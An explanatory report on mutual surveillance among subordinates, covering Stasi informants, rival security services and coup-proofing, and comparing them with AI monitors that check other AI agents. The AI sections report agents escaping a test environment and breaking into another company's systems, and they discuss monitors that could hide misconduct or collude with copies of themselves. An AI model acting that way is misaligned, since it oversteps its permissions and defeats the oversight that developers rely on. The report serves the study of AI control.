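# Mutual surveillance among subordinates, and whether AI systems can guard against each other

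## What is mutual surveillance among subordinates, and what is it for?

Mutual surveillance among subordinates is an arrangement in which people or organisations that serve the same ruler, government or company watch one another and report to it. It is usually meant to catch betrayal from inside, such as a general planning a coup or an official selling secrets. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, practised it through secret informants, and other governments have kept several security services and let them spy on each other. AI developers now use a similar arrangement, in which AI systems check the conduct of other AI systems. Whether this protects developers in the way rulers hoped it would protect them depends on what the arrangement needs to work, which is easier to see in the human case.

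### The principal's problem

In this report, the principal is the person or body that delegates work and fears betrayal, such as a ruler, a government or a company. A subordinate is a person, a service or an AI system that acts for the principal and could act against it, even if it never does. An AI system counts as a subordinate whether or not it has motives, because a company gives it work and access, and it can use that access in ways the company forbids.

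A principal has to delegate, and the abilities that make a subordinate useful are mostly the ones that make it dangerous. Political scientists call the military version of this problem the guardianship dilemma, because armed forces strong enough to protect a state are also strong enough to threaten it. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that this logic is weaker than it looks, because officers who overthrow a government must also defeat its enemies, so a strong outside threat gives them a reason to stay loyal. A ruler whose enemies are weak gets little protection from this.

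A principal cannot see everything its subordinates do, so it appoints another subordinate to watch them. Watching takes effort, and only the watcher knows what he saw, so he can shirk or lie. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) studies this problem and looks for contracts that make the monitor accountable for monitoring.

A second watcher placed over the first also needs watching, and so does a third placed over the second. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested arranging the watchers in a circle so that nobody goes unwatched: B monitors A, C monitors whether B is doing so, and A monitors C. But this gives each of the three some hold over their own overseer, which is a good basis for collusion.

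Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, worked out how much damage such bargains do when guardians care only about material reward and any two neighbours in the chain can make a corrupt deal. Suppose B has let A off and C finds out. Punishment would hurt B a lot and benefit C little, so B can offer C a bribe that leaves both better off. The same reasoning holds at every link. Strulovici concludes that no one guards the guardians unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about motives, since people also report their colleagues out of conviction, and sometimes out of dislike.

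B gives C a side payment, which is anything a wrongdoer gives a watcher to stay silent, whether money, a favour or a promise of promotion. Their deal is a form of collusion, which means an agreement or shared practice among subordinates, spoken or not, that defeats the principal's purpose. Officers who all know that nobody in the regiment tells on anybody have colluded, even if they have never discussed it.

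In mutual surveillance, the principal sets many subordinates to watch each other and counts on their not all failing at once, instead of looking for one watcher who deserves complete trust. This tries to manage the regress without solving it. The principal can use informants, who secretly report on the people around them while doing their ordinary jobs, or rival services, which are separate organisations with separate chains of command. Each rival service has something to gain by reporting the other's disloyalty to the principal.

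Both belong to coup-proofing, the measures a ruler takes to make a seizure of power by insiders less likely to be attempted or to succeed. Some of these measures, such as appointing relatives to military commands, involve no surveillance. Counterbalancing, which means keeping armed forces outside the regular military's command that can oppose it, works partly by force. A presidential guard can fight off a coup even if it reported nothing beforehand.

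### Finding plots and preventing them

In *Politics*, Aristotle listed spies among the tools of a tyrant and gave two reasons for using them. He wrote that fear of informers keeps people from saying what they think, and that those who speak anyway are easier to find out. These two purposes, deterrence and discovery, are easy to confuse but have different requirements, as the following invented case shows.

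A colonel wants to overthrow the president, but the one regiment he commands in the capital is not enough. He also needs the army's communications, at least part of the palace guard, and the brigade that holds the airport, so he has to sound out the signals officer, the guard commander and the brigadier. The president has ordered every officer to report disloyal talk, and has let it be known that he pays some of them to do it.

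Discovery happens if one of the three goes to the president. This requires a real watcher in the right place who understands what he hears and passes it on, and a president who believes him in time. The president then has a name, which may lead to others.

Deterrence happens earlier, while the colonel is still deciding whether to act. Suppose he thinks each colleague he approaches has a one in five chance of reporting him, independently of the others. His chance of getting through three conversations without being reported is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. If the plot requires him to approach ten people, it drops to about 11 per cent. He may well decide not to approach anyone.

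This arithmetic depends on what the colonel believes about his colleagues, so a few informants can deter him as well as many would if he thinks they are common, though they will discover much less. It also means that the deterrent is strongest against plots that need many people. A bodyguard with a pistol can act alone, so distrust among his colleagues does not hinder him.

Deterrence also does harm that discovery alone would not. Officers who fear informers stop talking frankly about anything, including the broken equipment and unpaid wages that the president would like to know about. Aristotle's tyrant accepts this gladly, since in the same passage he sets friends against each other as a policy in itself. Distrust does more harm to a principal who needs its subordinates to cooperate on difficult work.

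Deterrence is also hard to measure. Arrests give some idea of how many plots the informants found, but nobody can count the conversations people avoided for fear of informants. Defenders of any surveillance system can therefore credit it with preventing almost anything, and critics can reply that there was nothing to prevent. Evidence has to come from comparing countries, periods or experimental conditions with different levels of surveillance.

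### How a watcher fails

Suppose the colonel goes ahead, speaks to all three colleagues, and the president hears nothing.

The brigadier did not realize that the colonel was sounding him out about a coup. Conspirators rarely mention a coup at first, and the colonel only grumbled about the president's son-in-law and asked in passing how the brigade would respond to trouble in the capital. The brigadier took him for a bored man with a grievance. The brigadier was loyal and would have reported the conversation that evening if he had understood it.

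The signals officer understood at once and stayed silent. He may have taken a side payment. He may think the coup has a fair chance and not want its leaders to count him as an enemy if they win. Or he may be afraid of the colonel. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) analyses this fear as a game between a principal, an agent who may misbehave, and a monitor who knows whether he does. The agent threatens to retaliate against the monitor, and he can base the threat on anything he observes, including what the principal does next. If the president arrests people soon after the signals officer visits the palace, the colonel's friends can work out who talked. Acting promptly on reports can therefore expose the person who reported, even though it seems the obvious way to make reporting worthwhile.

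The guard commander joined. This does more harm than silence, because he brings troops with him and because the president still counts him as a watcher. He can tell the president that he has looked into the rumours about the colonel and found nothing in them. He can also denounce a loyal officer who was getting close to the truth. (False accusation is a danger of every informant system, with or without a plot behind it, and it is one reason why a president cannot simply believe whatever he hears.)

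These failures call for different remedies. Better training or closer access might have helped the brigadier, but a reward would not have, because he didn't know he had anything to report. The signals officer might respond to a reward or a way to report anonymously. The guard commander expects to become a minister soon, so only a very large reward would win him back.

From the palace, however, the three look identical, and they also look like three loyal officers in a month when nobody was plotting. How much the silence should reassure the president depends on whether his watchers fail separately or together. Suppose each of them, for whatever reason, fails to report a real plot half the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail to report one plot in eight. If they served in the same regiment, hold the same grievance and read the colonel's hints the same way, so that when one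 fails they all do, all three fail to report one plot in two, and the second and third watchers add nothing.

The difference also affects what the president should believe. If he initially put the chance of a plot at 10 per cent, hearing nothing from three independent watchers should lower it to about 1.4 per cent, while hearing nothing from three who fail together should lower it only to about 5.3 per cent. These numbers are also invented and leave out false alarms, but they show why variety among his watchers matters to him at least as much as their number.

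### Why the question now arises for AI

In this report, a model is one trained AI system. A developer can run many copies of the same model at once, each with its own inputs. Developers increasingly run copies as agents, giving each one a goal and some tools, letting it write and execute code, and coming back later for the outcome. The developer has then fully delegated the task and faces the old problem of finding out what the subordinate did.

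An AI agent leaves a transcript of its actions and often of its written reasoning, a fuller record than any president has had from a colonel, but the transcripts can be too long for people to read in the time available. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, took part in the outside investigation. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). A million tokens of English takes about fifty hours of steady reading. The investigators had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and they handed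 much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. That analysis took roughly $400,000 worth of model use.

That was an emergency, but developers face the same problem every day, and they use AI monitors to deal with it. An AI monitor is an AI system assigned to check the work or conduct of another. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI testing body, lists what monitoring ought to catch: mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and the pursuit of a strategy that nobody sanctioned. The colonel's story has counterparts to the last two but not to plain mistakes, which probably take up most of a monitor's time.

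OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such system. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If a breach of a critical security boundary seems likely, the system pages human staff, who have thirty minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that the system needs roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. It also expects that models will soon do most security work, "including defending against other models".

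Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a version in which investigative agents can review a full transcript and decide whether a human needs to see the case at all. A monitor that makes this decision controls what the principal hears, much as the signals officer did.

The three failures do not apply equally to every layer. A small detector that responds to patterns of internal activity can do little wrong except miss misconduct. A large model that reads a transcript and writes a verdict could also recognise misconduct and leave it out of the verdict, or help to cover it up. Experiments can test whether large models do either.

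Developers have practical reasons to check agents with their own strongest models, so the monitor is often the same model as the agent, or a close relative. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that developers now oversee the agents they use in-house mainly through AI monitors, which they often build from their own internal models.

Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes such an arrangement in unusual detail. Claude Opus 4.5, the immediate predecessor, supervised the company's internal use of its coding agent. For more than 90 per cent of employees, it checked at least a tenth of the code edits and system commands, and it raised about 10,000 flags a week. Another Claude model then removed common kinds of false alarm.

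The report also explained why the company trusted the Claude models that conducted and scored its safety evaluations. Staff had spent dozens of hours reviewing their output, and Opus 4.5 had behaved as expected in real use. A president would trust a guard commander for much the same reasons, having checked some of his work and seen no trouble so far. These reasons are reasonable, but they are weakest against a watcher who behaves well until the one occasion that matters.

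Surveillance can fail even when the watcher correctly reports a problem, because someone else may dismiss the report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company's automated monitors had flagged some flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, but human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A person had to rule on each flagged environment, and by the spring of 2026 problems were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them.

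An AI monitor can be a copy of the model it watches, a likeness with no close human parallel. The brigadier, the signals officer and the guard commander differ in age, family, ambition and nerve, and the president's safety depends on those differences. Copies of one model share the same training, so they may overlook the same hints, in which case a second and a third monitor add little, as with the officers from one regiment. They may also make the same choice in the same situation without exchanging a message. Agents that could do that would not need to sound each other out, so an informant would lose his chance to learn of a plot by being approached.

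## How did the Stasi's informant network work, and what did it achieve?

East Germany founded the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, in February 1950, a few months after the state was established. The Stasi served the ruling Socialist Unity Party (SED) as both a secret police force and a foreign intelligence service. Erich Mielke ran it from 1957 to 1989, by which time it had about 91,000 full-time staff. Its officers considered informants their most important instrument. The Stasi called an informant an *inoffizieller Mitarbeiter* (IM), or unofficial collaborator.

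Most of the people the informants watched were private citizens, whom the party had never trusted with power. But the Stasi used the same methods on people who did have power. It used one of its standard procedures, the OPK (a surveillance operation against a single person), partly to screen people in positions they could misuse, and it had a department dedicated to watching the army.

### Choosing and recruiting an informant

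In theory, a Stasi officer recruited an informant to fill a gap in what he knew. He wrote a "Requirement Profile" describing the task and the experience, abilities and personality it called for, then looked for somebody who fitted. Barbara Miller, in *A Completely Normal Biography?*, compared the files of ten informants with what they told her in interviews. The Stasi had recruited some of them this way. "Fuchs" (a cover name) worked in a prison, where he could build a network of informants among the inmates. "Stephana" had contacts in several religious groups.

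Officers concentrated on places where they expected trouble, such as church organisations, artistic circles and opposition groups. They preferred to recruit existing members, since an outsider would first have had to win the group's trust. They generally turned volunteers away, as Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) note in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*. A secret police force has good reason to be wary of volunteers, who may have a grudge or be working for somebody else.

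In practice, officers often took whoever was willing. According to Miller, some wrote the profile with a particular person already in mind. Officers also recruited many SED members, although the guidelines of 1968 allowed this only in exceptional cases. Mielke complained that in many regions as many as one new informant in three belonged to the party, and a Stasi study of 1968 put the share at 40.7 per cent. Party members were easy to recruit, so an officer had a reason to choose them if his superiors counted his informants. But they already supported the state, and few dissidents would have confided in them.

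The Stasi archive describes the next steps in a glossary published alongside the dissertation of Manfred Hempel, a senior Stasi officer who studied why people agreed to inform. The recruiting officer first secretly investigated the candidate. He then wrote a proposal, which his superiors had to approve. It contained an analysis of the candidate's character and a plan for the decisive conversation, including the time and place, what the officer meant to say, and what he would do if the candidate reacted unexpectedly.

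The officer also had to state whether he hoped to recruit the candidate through political conviction, material interest or compromising material, which could be used to put the candidate under pressure. The Stasi assumed that candidates would weigh effort, benefit and risk, so it told officers to consider what the candidate wanted. Officers often held several preliminary talks to persuade a candidate gradually.

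During the recruitment conversation, the officer tried to make the candidate feel that he was deciding freely. A candidate who agreed usually signed a pledge and chose a cover name. He showed he was serious by disclosing something confidential from his work or private life, and he received his first task immediately. These steps probably made it harder to back out later, because he now had something to hide from the people he reported on. The officer then wrote a report on the recruitment.

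### Meetings and checks

Informants met their handling officers in secret at regular intervals, sometimes in flats that helpers lent to the Stasi. In its last years the Stasi had about 12,000 to 13,000 handling officers for 189,000 informants, an average of about fifteen informants per officer.

The officer had not been in the room, so an informant could invent things, leave things out or protect a friend. The Stasi kept its informants ignorant of one another, mainly for secrecy, but this also let officers check their reports. Informants in the same circle reported on each other as well as on everybody else, so an officer could compare two accounts of the same evening by people who did not know a second account existed.

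This secrecy was hard to maintain where there were many informants. Miller recounts how the writer Rainer Schedlinski was meeting his officer in a car park when he saw another writer, Sascha Anderson, and hid. But Anderson had already spotted him and, since he worked for the same officer, guessed that Schedlinski did too. When Anderson reported the incident, the officer confirmed his guess and asked him not to tell Schedlinski, so Anderson now knew that his own account would have to match Schedlinski's.

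An informant could also cooperate with his target. "Rolf", who worked in a museum, had scruples about reporting on an acquaintance, Michael Beleites, and confessed to him. Beleites suggested that they write the reports together and present him as harmless, in the hope that the Stasi would lift its ban on his travelling abroad. "Rolf" agreed, at some risk to himself. This was much like collusion, but without a side payment, since "Rolf" gained only a better conscience. A second informant close to Beleites might have exposed them, so the Stasi's check on its informants depended on having enough of them near the same target.

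### Why people agreed

Hempel studied a group of informants from the Potsdam district that he described as representative, and some people who had refused to inform or had broken off contact. He sorted the reasons for agreeing to inform into eight kinds, and most people had more than one. The most common was seeing a social need for the work, at 60.5 per cent, followed by a sense of moral duty, at 49.1 per cent. Practical aims in life played a part for 36.9 per cent and personal advantage for 27.4 per cent, while 23.4 per cent had felt pressure or coercion.

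Hempel's figure for pressure includes every candidate who felt under pressure, whether or not an officer had applied any. A man who told himself he had no choice was counted even if nobody had threatened him.

The figures for political conviction deserve more suspicion. The informants were explaining their motives to the secret police, who held a file on each of them, and Hempel was writing for examiners at the ministry's own law school, so both had reasons to favor conviction over a less flattering motive. Still, long after the Stasi had gone, the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs also concluded that political ideals were the main motive, that money played a minor role and that blackmail was rare. His sources included files by Stasi officers, who may have exaggerated their recruits' idealism, but it seems unlikely that they invented most of it.

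Hempel quotes one informant whose former classmate had become a full-time Stasi officer. The informant moved in what he called reactionary circles, where people respected him and told him things, and he agreed to pass them on. He mentions neither money nor blackmail. Strulovici's argument about bribes leaves out informants like him.

Hempel also asked informants whether they considered the work honourable. Of those recruited through political conviction, 79.1 per cent said yes without reservation, against 53.8 per cent of those recruited through compromising material. Hempel also found that 95.6 per cent of informants whose handling officers rated their cooperation good thought the work honourable, against 53 per cent of those rated bad. Reluctant informants may have reported less, or officers may have given enthusiasts better ratings regardless of what their reports were worth.

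### How many informants there were

For years the usual estimate for 1989 was 174,000 informants. Müller-Enbergs raised it to 189,000, as DW reported in *Citizen Spies* (2008), and estimated that about 620,000 people had informed for the Stasi over its history. In 2013 another historian, Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, argued in *Stasi konkret* that the true figure for the last years was 109,000.

The gap of 80,000 comes mostly from a disagreement about whom to count as an informant. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter des Ministeriums für Staatssicherheit* (2013), the federal government told members of parliament that the Stasi itself counted 109,281 informants at the end of 1988. That count left out about 63,000 files on two kinds of helper. Some provided a flat, a postal address or a telephone for secret work. Others, whom the Stasi called "societal collaborators for security"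 (GMS), were known supporters of the state who passed on information under looser rules of secrecy. Müller-Enbergs included both and added about 15,000 informants of the foreign intelligence branch, although the Stasi's own total may already include these.

Kowalczuk objected that Stasi officers had often rented the secret flats themselves, so many of the files did not represent an additional informant. He also argued that many GMS dealt with the Stasi much as any official would have as part of his job.

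The agency that kept the Stasi's files, known by its German initials BStU, checked both objections against the files in its *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014). It found 872 files on secret flats and houses, of which 502 were usable. Of these, 245 (49 per cent) had no real informant. That seems to prove Kowalczuk right, but the sample may be misleading. The files were still in officers' rooms in the autumn of 1989, and officers may have destroyed the ones about real people first. The Stasi also began to list flats without an informant separately after 1983, so many of the empty files had probably already dropped out of the total.

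The results for the GMS were just as mixed. In the county of Nordhausen, the researchers read the files of all 144 GMS who were active at the end of 1988. Thirteen files contained no reports, and 51 people had reported only on work-related matters. But 43, or nearly 30 per cent, had also reported on their private surroundings.

BStU concluded that the uncertainties were too small to justify removing either group from the total. It also warned that the statistics count files, and that at all times a large number of "active" files were inactive, many of them lying untouched for long periods in the officers' steel cabinets. The number of people watching and reporting was therefore lower than the official total, though nobody can say by how much. This warning matters more for judging the network than the choice between 189,000 and 109,000.

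### The chance of an informant in the room

From these numbers we can estimate a risk that an East German had to consider before speaking openly, which was the chance that a group included an informant. Suppose that a share *s* of the population informs and that informants are distributed at random. The chance that one person is not an informant is 1 − *s*, and the chance that none of *n* people is an informant is (1 − *s*)^*n*. A group of *n* people therefore contains at least one informant with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*.

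East Germany had about 16.4 million inhabitants, so 189,000 informants made up 1.15 per cent of the population. At that share, a group of ten people had about an 11 per cent chance of including at least one informant. With Kowalczuk's lower figure, the chance was about 6.5 per cent. Even with the higher figure, a gathering needed sixty people before it was more likely than not to include an informant.

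Main Department I of the Stasi was responsible for the defence ministry, the armed forces and the border troops. Within the army it was called "Administration 2000" and its staff were known as liaison officers, but army commanders could not give them orders or demand an account of their work. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the online collection of the Stasi archive, the department had 22,585 informants and GMS in 1987. It covered just under 300,000 soldiers and civilian staff, or about thirteen people per informant.

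At this ratio, a circle of ten has about a 54 per cent chance of containing at least one informant. A colonel who has to sound out ten fellow officers for a coup would more likely than not speak to an informant, and loyal colleagues who aren't informants might also report him. If he needs to approach only three officers, the chance of speaking to an informant drops to about 21 per cent.

The army figure is too high, however. Some of the department's informants were neither soldiers nor civilian army staff, so they were not part of the population of 300,000. The informant count also includes GMS and presumably some dormant files.

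The assumption that informants were scattered at random is doubtful, both for the army and for the country as a whole, because the Stasi placed them deliberately. If all 189,000 informants were in one tenth of the country's circles, a circle of ten in that tenth would have about a 71 per cent chance of containing an informant. The average across all circles would fall from 11 to 7 per cent, because many informants would be watching the same people. That trade-off would be worthwhile for a secret police force if it had chosen the right circles to infiltrate.

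Informants clustered in one circle could check each other's account of a meeting, but they could all miss a plot that formed somewhere else. They heard the same gossip and tended to share a background, and Schedlinski and Anderson even shared an officer.

It is hard to say what the army's informants discovered. In 1988 Main Department I was running 59 full investigations of suspects (the Stasi called them operative Vorgänge) and 312 surveillance operations against single persons. That is one case for about every sixty informants, which the Stasi-Mediathek describes as comparatively few. There may have been few cases because soldiers who knew about the informants kept quiet, because the army was mostly loyal, or because the informants were not very good.

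East Germany's army never attempted a coup, but this is weak evidence that the informants prevented one, because the Soviet Union had hundreds of thousands of soldiers in the country and could have put down any attempt.

The Stasi watched its own people too. From 1958 to 1986, Main Department I monitored the ministry's guard regiment, the armed force that a disloyal Stasi leader would have needed most. Other departments looked for disloyalty among career officers but did not always find it. In January 1979 Werner Stiller, an officer in the foreign intelligence branch, escaped to West Germany with secret documents.

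### What it did to the people it watched

A report to the Stasi could have serious consequences without leading to an arrest. Students could lose their chance of a university place, employees could lose a promotion or their job, and the relatives of dissidents often got into trouble too. The Stasi used what it called *Zersetzung*, or decomposition, against people it regarded as enemies. Officers spread rumours with enough truth in them to be believable, until friends and colleagues no longer trusted the victim. Informants were useful for this because they knew which rumours would work.

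East Germans knew that informants existed, and historians have collected many recollections of friendships kept at a certain distance. But historians cannot tell from these recollections how much of the distrust the Stasi caused, which Lichter and colleagues tried to measure. Comparing counties that had many informants with counties that had few could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily where people already distrusted the state.

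Lichter and colleagues got around this by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. The party leadership in Berlin made nearly all political decisions, and the fifteen districts only carried them out. The party had also drawn the district borders in a hurry in 1952, for a mix of reasons. The neighbouring counties therefore had similar economies and the same laws. But they often had quite different numbers of informants, because the Stasi let its district offices decide how to secure their territory, and some recruited much more eagerly than others.

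A county might still have had many informants for some local reason, such as an important factory. To remove the influence of such reasons, the economists predicted each county's informant density from the average in the other counties of the same district. They then used only the differences in predicted density, which reflect how the district office operated. Economists call such a predictor an instrumental variable.

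The economists measured density as the share of each county's population who actively spied, averaged over 1980 to 1988. It ranged from 0.12 to 1.03 per cent across counties, with an average of 0.38 per cent. The rest of their data came from a long-running household survey that began interviewing East Germans in June 1990. The economists therefore knew where people had lived before the Wall fell and could follow them for up to twenty years, even if they moved.

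An increase in informant density of one standard deviation, or about one more informant for every 700 inhabitants, lowered people's trust in strangers by 0.1 of a standard deviation. It worsened a measure of reciprocal behaviour by 0.18, with people more willing to retaliate when wronged. It also reduced monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. Fewer people became self-employed, and interest in politics fell. The effects on trust came before the effects on income, which fits the economists' view that distrust helped cause the economic damage. They found that differences in education accounted for much of that damage.

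The effect on trust is modest for any one person, but it is remarkable that it was still detectable in survey answers from 2003 and 2008, more than a decade after the Stasi was dissolved. Lichter and colleagues published a later version of the study in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2021, and again concluded that spying had caused a lasting decline in trust in other people and in institutions.

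A zealous district office that recruited many informants may also have tapped more telephones or arrested more people, so the estimates reflect the Stasi's local activity as a whole and cannot isolate the effect of informants. Every county had informants, so the study compares more surveillance with less and cannot show how trusting East Germans would have been without the Stasi.

The party, like Aristotle's tyrant, had some use for this distrust, but it also wanted a productive economy.

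### Why so much information did not save the regime

In 1989 the informant network was still close to its greatest size and the Stasi knew about the opposition, yet the state collapsed within a few months. On 1 June the Stasi sent the party leadership a report that counted about 160 opposition groups with roughly 2,500 members. Officers knew many of the members by name, and some of them were Stasi informants.

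One common explanation is overload. The Stasi collected far more than it could use, and an officer with fifteen informants also had suspects to investigate and candidates to vet. The untouched files in the steel cabinets fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that officers recruited people they had no use for. Mielke himself complained about officers who recruited informants first and wondered afterwards what those informants could do. In either case, the size of the network gave the party a false idea of its strength.

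Information also changed on its way up. "Rolf" and Beleites wrote harmless reports to mislead an officer, but officers had their own reasons to reassure their superiors, since an officer who warned of an uprising also admitted that he had failed to prevent it. On 31 August 1989 Mielke asked his regional commanders about the mood in the country and whether another 17 June was about to break out, referring to the day in 1953 when strikes and demonstrations spread across East Germany. One commander answered that it would not happen, because they were there to prevent it. Other officers at the meeting did report discontent, so the Stasi's leaders had warnings before the Wall opened ten weeks later.

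I think overload and flattery mattered less than how little the leadership did about the bad news that reached it. People were angry about shortages, the rigged local elections in May and the ban on travelling to the West. Arresting the members of 160 small groups would not have resolved these grievances. The party would have had to change its policies, and its leader, Erich Honecker, refused.

Informants were also of little use once the protests had grown. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and they could join without first sounding out colleagues in secret. Informants in the crowd could have told the Stasi little that it couldn't already see. Only force could have stopped the march, but the police and troops in the city held back, and the Soviet Union kept its soldiers in their barracks.

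Eight days later, Honecker lost his post to his colleagues in the Politburo, the party's highest body, rather than to the demonstrators. The members agreed among themselves to remove him and voted him out on 17 October. Mutual surveillance exists to catch this kind of plot among subordinates. Mielke, who commanded every informant in the country, sat on the Politburo and also voted to remove Honecker.

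## Do rival security services that watch each other prevent coups?

When Mielke voted to remove Honecker, there was no second secret service to warn Honecker, because East Germany had concentrated secret-service work in one ministry. Many other rulers have divided this work among several organisations and set them to watch each other, so that no single security chief can decide whether the ruler stays in power. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examined how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did this.

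Coups used to be common in Arab states. Officers attempted fifty-five between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, and the last brought Hafez al-Asad to power. He and Saddam Hussein of Iraq were both still president when Quinlivan wrote. Neither lost power to a coup. Asad died in office in 2000, and an American-led invasion removed Saddam in 2003.

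### The design

In all three countries, each ruler gave the posts that mattered most in a coup to relatives or to members of his own tribe or sect. He built a second armed force with its own chain of command. He also kept several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watched the army and one another and reported to him separately.

Because the agencies' duties overlap, an agency that hides or misses a plot risks being exposed by a competitor. Quinlivan compares the arrangement to a market with many sellers of security and one demanding buyer. Competition matters more for security agencies than for the army, because a ruler can survive an idle army but can fall if a security agency doesn't do its job. Each agency also needs its own direct line to the ruler. By one account, only three or four people in Syria, all security chiefs, had the right to telephone Asad.

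The second armed force only has to stop the units that could reach the palace, not defeat the whole army, so it needs heavy weapons and a base near the capital. Saudi Arabia stationed its regular army near the borders and put National Guard garrisons between the army and Riyadh. The Guard recruits from tribes with old ties to the royal family.

Family and sect can supply only a limited number of men. Saddam's tribe made up about 0.1 per cent of Iraq's population. Quinlivan calculated that even if every man aged 20 to 39 serves, a community needs more than 70,000 members to provide 10,000 soldiers, roughly the lower ranks of one division. A tribe can therefore fill the command posts, but a ruler who wants a large counterweight force must also recruit people with weaker ties to him.

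All three rulers also trained their regular officers well, even though those officers might plot against them. Quinlivan argues that good training makes officers more cautious. A competent officer works out how many units he would need to beat the parallel force and concludes that he needs a lot of them, so he has to approach their commanders. Each conversation adds to his risk, as it did to the colonel's.

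### Who watched whom in Iraq

In June 1973, Nazim Kzar, the security chief of Iraq's ruling Baath Party, attempted a coup. It was badly organised and had little political support, but it almost succeeded because he was the regime's only security chief. The regime responded by creating more security agencies and repeatedly reshuffling them.

Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police*, lists four internal agencies under Saddam: the General Security Directorate, the Directorate of Military Intelligence, the General Directorate of Intelligence and the Special Security Organization. The Popular Army, the Republican Guard, the Special Republican Guard and Saddam's Fedayeen existed alongside the regular army. Greitens found no authority that coordinated them. Quinlivan describes another agency, the Military Security Service, which was independent of the others and had about 5,000 staff, enough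 to place agents at every level of every army formation.

The Republican Guard's main task was to protect the regime from the army. It began as a small force in the capital, and Saddam filled it with party members and increasingly with men from his home town, Tikrit. It had only about one brigade when Iraq invaded Iran in 1980. By 1986 it had seven, and after a crisis meeting in March 1987 it grew to twenty-eight. Tikrit could not supply that many soldiers, so the Guard took in students and capable officers from many communities. These recruits made it a better fighting force but gave Saddam less reason to trust it.

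After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein formed the Special Republican Guard, whose duties included protecting the core of the regime from the ordinary Republican Guard. Each force that watches another must itself be watched, and Saddam dealt with this problem by keeping the innermost force small and choosing its members with special care.

The political scientist Risa Brooks adds that regular rotations and purges left few officers in one post long enough to organise a coup, and that Saddam punished suspected plotters severely. Security men also had reason to stay loyal because they had taken part in the regime's crimes and could not expect a new government, or the public, to forgive them. Kurdish rebels captured a prison defended by 300 secret policemen and guards, and a journalist reported that none of them survived.

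Defeat in Kuwait in 1991 tested the arrangement. Army units around Basra rebelled, and the revolt spread north within days, but Baghdad stayed quiet. At least two Republican Guard brigades were in the city, and the police remained at their posts. Quinlivan credits these forces only in part, since many people in Baghdad owed their jobs to the regime, which also still controlled the food supply.

In Syria, Asad survived a threat from one of his parallel forces because he had others to use against it. He had put his brother Rifaat in command of the Defense Companies, a parallel force that had grown to four brigades. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, he came to suspect that Rifaat meant to replace him, and Rifaat had more troops in Damascus than anybody else. Asad brought in the Special Forces and part of an armoured division to reinforce the Republican Guard. The two sides faced each other from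 late February 1984 until the end of March, when Rifaat gave way after meeting his brother. Asad then sent him abroad and reduced the size of his force.

These cases illustrate the design well, but they are poor evidence that it prevents coups, because Quinlivan chose regimes that had survived. Quinlivan cites the historian Eliezer Be'eri, who noted that military governments had failed to solve their countries' problems and that officers had lost prestige through defeat. Those changes could have reduced the number of coups even without a Republican Guard.

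### De Bruin's comparison

Measuring the effect of counterbalancing requires data on rulers who used it and fell as well as those who used it and survived. The political scientist Erica De Bruin assembled such a dataset and described it in *Mapping coercive institutions* (2021). It covers 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. In an interview, *6+1 Questions* (2021), she said she used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to record who supervised each force, how it was staffed and equipped, and where it was deployed. These details let her distinguish forces that could oppose the army from those that existed only on paper or belonged to the army's own chain of command.

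De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, used data of this kind to answer two separate questions: whether a coup attempt succeeds once it has begun, and whether anyone attempts a coup in a given country and year.

Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, and this does not seem to be because those rulers had weaker armies. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, which discusses De Bruin's later book, she found that an army's strength correlated only weakly with coup success and with counterbalancing.

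But counterbalancing was not associated with fewer coup attempts, and creating a new security force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. De Bruin's explanation is that officers resent losing money, weapons and influence to the new force, and some attempt a coup before it becomes strong.

A ruler's yearly risk of losing power to a coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. Nearly half of all attempts succeed. Suppose a ruler without a counterweight faces a 4 per cent chance of an attempt each year and a 50 per cent chance that it succeeds, so his yearly risk is 2 per cent. If a rival force cuts the chance of success to 30 per cent, his risk falls to 1.2 per cent. But if creating the force raises the chance of an attempt to 7 per cent in the next year, his risk that year is 2.1 per cent, slightly higher than before. The figures other than the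 50 per cent success rate are invented, but the example shows how creating a counterweight can raise the risk of a coup at first, even if having one lowers the risk later.

The finding on attempts is evidence against the idea that rival services prevent coups through surveillance. De Bruin counts only overt actions as attempts, so a plot that an agency quietly breaks up is excluded. If rival services often discovered plots, or deterred officers from making them, rulers who had such services should have faced fewer attempts.

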